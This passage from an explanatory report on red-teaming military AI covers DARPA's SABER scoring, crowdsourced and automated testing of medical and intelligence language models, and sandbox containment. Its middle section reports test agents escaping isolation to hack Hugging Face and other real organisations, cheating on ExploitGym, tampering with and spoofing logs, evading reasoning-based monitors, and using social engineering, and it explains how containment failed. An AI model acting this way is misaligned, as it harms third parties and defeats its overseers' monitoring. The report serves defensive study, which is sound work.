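For the surveillance drone, an observer would sit near the analyst and write down when the analyst first doubted the alerts, what they checked, and whom they told. If the analyst never noticed anything, the army may need better on-screen warnings. If they noticed but blamed a faulty camera, training would probably help more. The attack's success rate is the same in both cases, so the organisers need the observer's notes to tell them apart. The observer should also watch the runs without an attack, because an analyst who raises the alarm in those too has not really detected an attack.

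### Debriefing, fixing and repeating

At the debrief, the red team goes through its log with the operators and owners and matches each action to what people saw at the time. Sinha and colleagues say the red team should demonstrate each vulnerability and argue fairly for how much it matters, and the owners should work with the team on a remedy. Findings should also reach other programmes that use similar models. Sinha and colleagues cite a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had the same one.

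After a fix, testers should repeat the unattacked runs as well as the attacks. Suppose engineers add a filter to the drone's vision software, and the drone now succeeds in 16 of 20 runs without an attack and 13 of 20 under attack. The mission effect, which is the gap between the two success rates, has fallen from 35 percentage points to 15, but half of that fall came from the drone getting worse in ordinary conditions. An army that expects few attacks might be better off without the filter.

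SABER includes the repetition but not the fixing. DARPA told bidders that the blue teams would receive feedback, but that making their systems more robust was outside the programme's scope. The later experiments, in months three, six and nine, are there to improve the attacks. DARPA scores them with a measure of red-team effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack gives a higher score. DARPA expects scores to rise 10%, 20% and 40% above the month-one baseline in the three later experiments.

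The team can reach these targets without doing any more damage. With the drone's P of 0.61, a T of 0.8, a C of 0.6, and weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the score is about 1.53. If the team then finds a quicker and cheaper way to do the same damage, lowering T to 0.3 and C to 0.2, the score rises by 52% to about 2.32. Cheap attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but anyone who reads only the score might think that the drone had become easier to defeat. Bastian's slides also describe 1/ARTE as a proxy for operational security risk, which appears to be inverted, since a stronger attack makes that number smaller.

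A rising score would not fully confirm Bastian's hypothesis, because by month nine the team will have both new tools and months of experience with the same type of vehicle. To separate the effects of the two, DARPA would need a second team that gained the same experience with only the old tools, but its published plan does not include one.

### SABER's contracts and results so far

DARPA has hired several contractors to build the attack tools. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to the defence company BAE Systems for techniques of all four kinds. That contract runs from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028 and drew 51 bids, according to the contract database HigherGov (2026). Kitware (2026), a research software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May.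 It leads work on physical-world attacks and will take part in field tests. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million in February, according to an award notice that BidPulsar republished.

SABER's contractors are mainly building better ways to attack, which other programmes can later use to test their defences. DARPA told bidders that the programme "is not interested in defense", although some of this coverage makes it sound defensive and Kitware says it will develop techniques to protect against attacks.

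If the programme's schedule is counted from BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments would then have taken place by early December 2026. DARPA's programme page gives no results, and none had appeared in news coverage or research papers by then, so for now SABER is useful as an example of how to run an exercise but can't be used to judge how vulnerable military AI is. The lack of results doesn't suggest that the attacks failed, because much of the work is classified and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

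Public demonstrations of similar vehicles do not supply the missing information. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that in October 2026 DARPA showed four autonomous ground vehicles from its RACER programme hunting simulated enemies at Fort Knox, with a human approving each engagement. One SABER bidder had assumed that RACER vehicles would be the targets, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. But the Fort Knox event was a demonstration, not a red-team test, and its vehicles worked as a group, whereas DARPA told SABER bidders to assume that systems would operate independently.

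### What organisers give up for a manageable exercise

Organisers often script the attack, fixing in advance what the team will do and when. A scripted team can't adapt as a real enemy would. If paint fails against the drone, the team just records a failure, even though a real enemy would try branches the next day. But a script makes runs safer and similar enough to compare, which organisers need in order to calculate mission effect. One solution is to let the team experiment freely until it finds its best attack, then repeat that attack under fixed conditions to measure it.

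Warning the operators distorts the result in a different way. An analyst who expects an attack will probably check every report against the video, so the measured effect of the attack will be too small. The analyst may also start to distrust correct alerts, which lowers the success rate even in runs without an attack. Organisers still give warnings because an operator who mistakes a test for a real emergency might crash an aircraft or disconnect a network that other units need. They could tell the analyst that attacks may happen during the month, without saying on which days, and give only the safety staff the schedule.

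A red team that is kept off the network cannot try the combined attacks that an exercise like SABER is meant to find. Commanders have good reason to insist on this restriction when the same network carries real operations. The team can break things safely on a cyber range, an isolated network built for practising or testing attacks, but a clean copy of the ground station may lack the forgotten accounts and shared passwords that would let an intruder into the real one.

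Testers also have to compromise because tests are short. DOT&E (2016) reported that years of testing had shown that a dedicated adversary, given enough time, can get in with compromised credentials. A red team without credentials could therefore waste much of a short test proving this again. The office told testers to obtain credentials from the system's operators or extend the schedule. With borrowed credentials, the team can spend its time on the mission, but the test doesn't show whether the defenders would have noticed the theft. SABER's team has to gain its own access, so if it fails to get in during a week-long event, that will be little evidence that an enemy with a year would fail too.

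Even with generous rules, the red team may be less capable than the enemy it plays. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019), which drew on nearly 40 assessments with commands and services and more than 60 test events, warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's cyber red teams and hostile states. That finding is several years old and concerns conventional cyberattacks. But AI red teams are newer and have no certification scheme of their own, so they are probably no closer to matching a hostile state.

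## Using AI agents as attackers and keeping them inside the test

A human red team with a week on site can try only a few ways into the drone's ground station, but an enemy could set hundreds of AI agents on it at once. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps without a person approving each one. To imitate this enemy realistically, a red team needs its own agents. But in 2026, agents in tests run by three organisations targeted real companies or people, so organisers also have to keep the agents inside the exercise.

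### How capable the agents are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps and nine milestones, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. In one attempt, an agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

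AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. These are its results for three models from 2026, one of which it tested in two versions:

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
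| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first Mythos Preview completed 22. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, provides the later counts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count for GPT-5.5 of 2 of 10. A result of 3 in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than the table suggests.

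The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run network because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. An agent with that ability might well exploit the neglected computer in the drone's ground station, but a blue team might notice the agent within minutes.

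*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a newer test of OpenAI's latest flagship model by Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers. The model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones, which suggests that strong defences still matter. It scored 52% on evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

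An enemy doesn't need access to the best commercial models. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter cyber tasks about four months after Opus 4.6 came out. No company can cut off an enemy that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

The US Army is already planning for an adversary like this. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, set during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks on Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to suggest existing AI tools that would help the defenders. They also discussed old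 equipment and uneven modernisation, which leave weak points in Army networks.

The head of Army Cyber Command took away 19 points to work on, none of them a specific product. The Army wants to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Because nobody attacked a network during the exercise, it shows what the Army is worried about but not how well its networks would withstand an attack.

Agents are useful to a red team mainly because they make attacks easier to repeat. Unlike a human tester, an agent can start each run with no memory of what worked last time, so organisers can repeat an attack on the ground station 20 times under nearly the same conditions. In a combined attack, people would still have to do the physical work, such as painting the trucks.

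### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. As it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wanted to learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need. It had therefore switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

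The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between July 11 and 13, gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

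METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. OpenAI says its scorer didn't contain the check they were trying to satisfy, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

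Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 19, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation that linked the activity to the breach the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the unauthorised message board. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and resumed cyber tests two days later.

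OpenAI has since disabled ExploitGym, locked away the main model involved and begun rebuilding the isolation around its research systems. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI refined that monitoring with this incident in mind, and the next one may look different.

The outside review was also narrow. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

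### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. It had been measuring the models' hacking ability before release with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests.

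In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

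Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It notified the three organisations on July 27, and the two it had reached hadn't noticed anything. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught it. That criticism looks stronger since August, when Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

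Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July, it thought the problem was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because they had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. In a later assessment, it said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original test with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

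Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for the testers. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still too high a rate to rely on for containment.

### AISI's 122 runs

In late July, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and attack as a capable human would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

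In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself. It is now adding one, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task is solvable.

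Accounts of the instructions differ slightly. AISI says it didn't specifically tell the agents to avoid social engineering or misuse of the open internet. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and some systems that were out of scope. If both accounts are right, the agents were told some of the limits, and some of them still went beyond those limits.

### Building a range that contains the agents

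A range for the drone's ground station needs several barriers, because each of these tests relied on one barrier that failed or was missing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The agent's environment should connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks them to have the model try to escape the environment beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

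Cutting the direct connection may not be enough. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection, but they could reach shared internal services that had one. OpenAI now wants two independent layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that a single fault doesn't open both.

The agents still need targets and tools to attack them with. Range staff can copy software packages in advance and build stand-ins for email, maps or a supplier's website. A stand-in must not pass requests on to the real service. Staff also need to check invented names, because one of the fictional companies in Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real website. Similarly, a military scenario should not give an invented enemy headquarters the network address of a real one.

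Passwords and access keys should work only inside the range. If engineers copy the ground station for a test, they have to replace every real password, including those in old configuration files. Separate keys for each run would also help. OpenAI had given many test environments the same key, which it removed after the July 5 incident. But its agents also found real credentials that other people had exposed online, and only isolation from the internet protects against that.

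**Monitoring** has to be live to prevent harm. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. In later tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Range staff should therefore compare an agent's actions and network traffic with the limits of the test, whatever explanation the agent gives. They should also store logs where agents cannot change them. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

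Someone must also have the authority to stop the test without first proving that something is wrong. Under OpenAI's new procedure, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this rule had been in place on June 27, it might have ended the run two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face.

If an agent escapes the test, the people whose systems it reaches need to know quickly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on July 20, a week after the intrusion, and Anthropic told the three affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. A defence ministry should decide beforehand who will contact those affected and what they may disclose. Otherwise, staff could lose days asking whether a classified programme may warn a civilian company.

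Better task design also reduces the risk. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. AISI's prompts led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within its limits. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a solution exists and to phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "you should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, when the statement "you do not have internet access" would be false. But AISI's agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task, so these precautions cannot replace the barriers.

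A short trial of the range won't reveal every problem. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 trial runs would have about a 4% chance of including such a case. But the odds depend heavily on the set-up. With AISI's open connection, about one run in 12 included out-of-scope actions.

### How far this applies to a military range

The comparison is weakest on network access. A defence ministry could put its range on a network with no physical link to the internet, and an agent there could not have reached Hugging Face. The agent might still reach other military systems on the same network, including those of allies. The sandboxes that Congress has ordered and the test range planned under NSPM-11 will contain an agent only if their designers separate them from everything else of value.

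Military tests may also involve fewer runs. AI companies run thousands of attempts at very hard problems, while a drone exercise might use 20 runs against one ground station, with staff watching each, so a rare failure has fewer chances to occur. However, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and a military red team would probably have to do without much of that protection because it needs a model that will attack.

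A military exercise also makes an escape harder to recognise, because the blue team expects strange traffic and may mistake a real intrusion into a neighbouring network for part of the exercise. Staff who know the schedule and the permitted targets should therefore monitor the boundary of the range separately. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI went public. A classified range would have fewer outsiders to notice a mistake, so separate monitoring matters more there. The consequences of an escape could also be worse, since a foreign government that traced an attack to a military computer might not believe it was an accident.

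### Does isolation make the test too easy?

A real intruder could look up the ground station's equipment, download a new tool and rent a server to attack from. An agent without internet access can't do any of this, so it may fail where a real intruder would succeed. AISI allowed internet access for this reason, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the danger.

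Defenders of isolation can reply that range staff can supply many of these resources themselves. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and now expects testers to justify internet access each time. An open connection can also distort the results. OpenAI's agents used theirs to look for answers, so a good score could have reflected cheating instead of hacking skill. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. Runs that share material in this way are not independent, so counting their successes exaggerates what one agent can do alone.

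I think the reply is right for most tests, but copied tools go out of date and no set of stand-ins is complete.

Tests on a sealed range will therefore tend to underestimate an enemy who has internet access. Organisers can estimate by how much if they add a few runs in which agents can reach a short list of approved sites while a person watches and can cut the connection. If agents delete the drone's alerts in 4 of 20 sealed runs and 5 of 20 runs with web access, the army has little reason to open the range any further.

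## Testing language models with large groups and automated tools

A sealed range can show whether an AI agent is able to break into the drone's ground station, but not whether a chatbot gives a soldier bad medical advice. Bad advice sets off no alarm, so a tester has to know what good advice looks like to recognise the failure. In 2024, the Pentagon had more than 200 medical staff probe three language models by hand, and in March 2026 it asked companies for software that could attack and score any vendor's model automatically.

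### The medical pilot

The 2024 exercise was part of the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program, a program of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, the technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with help from two military health organisations. The Defense Health Agency says it took place in the fall of 2024, and the Pentagon announced the results on January 2, 2025.

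Participants tested two possible uses of a model. It summarised clinical notes so that a doctor could take in a patient's history quickly, and it served as a chatbot that gave medical advice. The pilot covered only a small part of military medicine's AI work, which already included more than 120 active projects when officials counted them in January 2024.

Most public information about the method comes from a spokesperson's answers in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*. Clinicians and healthcare analysts who had expressed interest took part voluntarily. They invented patients and used the models as they might at work, such as to summarise a record or get clinical advice. The organisers kept the participants anonymous and hid which company had made each model.

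Hiding the models' names from the doctors testing them was sensible, since a doctor who likes one company's product may go easier on it. But the Pentagon also declined to name the models afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to anything the military now uses.

A large group is good at finding rare faults. If a model recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation in 1,000, five doctors who each hold ten conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^50). With 200 doctors, the chance rises to about 86% (1 − 0.999^2,000). These figures assume that the conversations are independent, which isn't quite true because doctors with similar training ask similar questions. Even 200 doctors would miss the fault if it concerned a drug that none of them thought to mention.

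### What counted as a finding

The participants produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, doesn't define a finding or break the total down by model, use or severity. It also doesn't give the number of conversations, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The word "potential" suggests that some of the findings were unconfirmed.

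The spokesperson said that some findings concerned demographic bias but gave no examples. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a plausible example that Microsoft's Copilot generated when the researchers asked it about military medicine: a model trained on data from healthy young men might give an older woman bad advice.

A clinician could check a chatbot for bias by asking it about two fictional patients who differ only in age or sex. There is sometimes a good medical reason for different advice, so the clinician has to judge whether there is one here. The answers can also differ by chance. If a chatbot sends each patient to hospital 90% of the time, a single pair of answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the tester would have to ask about each patient many times before calling the difference a bias.

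An earlier exercise in the programme had a clearer definition. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) describes a contest in which two software companies would divide $24,000 among participants according to a scoring rubric. The organisers used the legal definition of bias, a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects. This gives testers a fairly precise target, but it excludes errors that affect everyone equally, such as a chatbot giving all users the same dangerous dose.

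### What followed the pilot

The Pentagon promised benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and said the findings would shape its policy on generative AI. CDAO was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises.

The datasets were probably the most valuable of these, because the three models from 2024 would soon be out of date. For example, if a clinician noticed that a summary left out a penicillin allergy, CDAO could write 50 fictional records that each contain an important allergy, and count how many of the allergies appear in a new model's summaries. The department could then give the same records to every new vendor.

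No report, dataset or playbook from the pilot had appeared publicly by late 2026. In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* still called the study "yet-unpublished". CDAO may have kept the datasets private because vendors could train their models on published questions. But it could still publish the rules for counting findings or the kinds of failure that participants saw.

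Other medical researchers have published more. The closest civilian counterpart, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, came with a dataset of adversarial prompts and manual annotations that other researchers can reuse. Published error rates would be especially useful for note summaries, because the rates vary so widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on such summaries, cites studies in which models invented information at rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A military hospital can't tell from "over 800 findings" where in that range its own model would fall. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

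It is unclear whether the programme continues. In January 2025, officials were looking for new CAIRT projects and partners. That August, the department moved CDAO under its research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). DefenseScoop reports that the office also lost its chief technology officer's directorate, along with many senior leaders and technical staff. In August 2026, the office's web page on AI assurance contained only the words "Coming Soon". No later CAIRT exercise is publicly known, although the department could be running them unannounced.

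### Opening the test to the public

Humane Intelligence also organised exercises outside the military in late 2024. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) use three of them in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* to argue for public red-teaming, in which a government body recruits ordinary residents to test AI systems.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | What they tried to do |
|---|---|---|---|
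| Pentagon medical pilot | Over 200 military clinicians and analysts | Three unnamed language models | Simulate medical work with fictional patients |
| NIST pilot, online | 457 enrolled US residents aged 18 or over | Three language models | Obtain harmful meal advice, faulty travel plans and film spoilers |
| CAMLIS security conference | Two teams drawn from the NIST pilot's 30 top scorers | Models or applications from four owners | Trigger six kinds of risk and judge whether the categories were useful |
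| Singapore challenge | Testers across nine countries | Language models | Find linguistic and cultural bias |

Almost anyone could enter the first of the two American exercises, and the organisers then drew the conference teams from its best performers. This is a cheap way to find talented testers whom a company would never have thought to hire. However, the conference teams had to attack office software, and someone good at extracting film spoilers may not be good at that.

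Kennedy and colleagues want public exercises to make up for two weaknesses of in-house testing. A company's own red team may know too much about the product, look only for harms the company has already listed, or consist of people with similar backgrounds. Standard lists of AI harms can also be too general for the setting where people will use a system. The medical pilot partly addressed these weaknesses by hiding the models' names and recruiting people who knew military medicine.

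The paper gives less evidence than its argument needs. Participants in the NIST pilot tried to cause as many violations as possible and received scores, but Kennedy and colleagues don't explain how points were earned or how often attempts succeeded. The scoring matters because a contest that rewards every violation equally, rather than only new kinds, encourages people to repeat one easy trick instead of looking for others. They concede that red-teaming is "not a silver bullet" and lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. They say each format has strengths and weaknesses but don't specify them. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, so their claim that the approach delivers meaningful results needs independent support.

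Singapore's government is now using data from its exercise to develop benchmarks and other tools. The Pentagon said it would do roughly the same with the medical findings.

A defence ministry could use the funnel to test unclassified software, perhaps with its own employees in place of the public. It couldn't invite every adult resident to test the drone's language model on real intelligence, and most residents couldn't judge the quality of a report on a column of trucks.

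### One test harness for every vendor

Automated testing is easier to repeat. On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an "evaluation harness". This is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks and scores the results. The project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, is meant to serve many programmes and to run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

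If two companies offered language models to write the surveillance drone's reports, the harness would connect to each model through a standard interface and send both the same vehicle marks. A scoring system would compare the reports with answers the government had agreed on, and another part would present the results to officials. When either company released a new version, the harness could run the whole test again. Few hospitals could spare their doctors for testing often enough to keep up with the department's 30-day target for adopting new models.

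The government also wants vendors to supply a method for writing the benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the method must break a mission into measurable tasks, set clear scoring rules and use open models, which anyone can download, as a baseline. If a vendor's model scores 80% and an open model scores 79%, the vendor's product adds little on that test. The benchmarks must also resist gaming, such as training a model on the test questions.

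The harness must support automated red-teaming, including adversarial prompts and known attack patterns. For the drone, it could hide instructions in thousands of invented news reports and count how often the instructions change the model's output.

DIU insists that no vendor or type of model should have a systematic advantage, according to Peck, a Defense News correspondent. Testers could give an attacking program the same number of attempts against each model, say 1,000, and let it adapt its prompts to what works on that model. This would be fairer than sending every model the same attacks, because a vendor that has seen those attacks can train its model against them and make it look safer than it is.

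The harness also has to simulate poor or broken connections. If the drone's link drops half of the vehicle marks, its language model might report a quiet road because nothing in its input shows that marks are missing. A tester could send the same marks over a good link, a slow one and a broken one, and check whether the report includes a warning to the analyst about the gap. Bad weather can cause this failure as easily as jamming can, so the test is worth running even for programmes that expect no attack.

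DIU wants to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two as a team. Suppose analysts working alone get 78 of 100 reports right. With a language model's help, they get 91 right in normal conditions but only 70 when the model is under attack, because they trust some of the altered drafts. The team then does better overall unless the enemy attacks more than about 62% of the reports (13/21). But an enemy would choose which reports to attack, probably the ones that matter most, so this comparison may overstate the model's benefit.

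Figures like these require real analysts, and enough of them that a few unusually good ones don't skew the result. This part of the harness would therefore be slower and more expensive than the rest. DIU also wants to measure the analysts' workload, since a model that improves accuracy slightly but doubles the time per report may be useless during a battle.

Companies had until March 24 to respond. News coverage had reported no contract award by late 2026, so it is unconfirmed whether DIU chose a vendor or whether the harness exists. CDAO has also asked industry for tools to test generative AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

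Even if a test harness worked, nobody would be obliged to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon standardise safety thresholds in procurement and add adversarial stress tests before deployment.

### What experts and automated prompts each miss

Experts are better at noticing plausible but wrong answers. A summary that leaves out a patient's blood thinner may read well and contain nothing a filter would flag. An automated scorer catches the omission only if someone has already specified that the drug matters.

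Experts also think of situations that prompt writers don't. The organisers of the ChatGPT exercise in medicine put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, and the technical participants knew how to phrase prompts that tested the model's limits. One reason to mix the two groups is that neither could easily have done the other's part.

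The choice of software can undo that advantage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a tool's design determines which testers can use it and which threats they can test for. If a tool accepts attacks only as computer code, most clinicians won't contribute any.

A doctor testing a language model might rephrase a question five times, but an automated tool can try 10,000 versions, including misspellings and odd formatting that no doctor would think to type. It can also repeat each version often enough to separate a real pattern from chance, and run the same attacks again after an update. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) built AI agents that probe medical models for weaknesses in robustness, privacy, fairness and factual accuracy. Physicians still reviewed failures and helped interpret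 the medically relevant ones. The study was published in a journal in July 2026.

Physicians are still needed because most of the answers an automated scorer flags may be safe. Suppose a harness collects 100,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerous, and its scorer catches 95% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It will flag 95 dangerous answers and 999 safe ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers is dangerous. A group of physicians could sort through those 1,094 answers in a few days, though they could never have read all 100,000. To have a chance of finding the five dangerous answers the scorer missed, they would also have to read a sample of the answers it did not flag.

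Ordinary medical benchmarks are no substitute for testing with large groups or automated tools. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compared seven models on diagnosis and the analysis of medical records. Two did best, but all seven were substantially vulnerable in a simulated attack on their safeguards, which included requests for disinformation.

These results come from separate exercises on different models. A fairer comparison would have clinicians and an automated tool test the same model for the same number of hours, then check how many of their findings overlap.

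### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

The military already uses commercial language models on a large scale. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal for its more than three million personnel, with a version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, it added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok from Starshield AI. By then, more than 1.7 million people had used the portal, according to MeriTalk.

The main publicly known check on these models is a security clearance. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the two new models have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, notes that Gemini has the same clearance. Impact levels concern the security of cloud services and their data, so a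 model could meet that standard and still leave an allergy out of a summary or treat two similar patients differently.

It is unconfirmed whether the department also red-teamed the models' answers before adding the models. It may have done so without publishing the results, and the companies run their own tests. CDAO has offered staff a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI since December 2024, as it announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), but it isn't publicly known whether anyone applied it to these three models or tested them on the benchmark datasets from the medical pilot.

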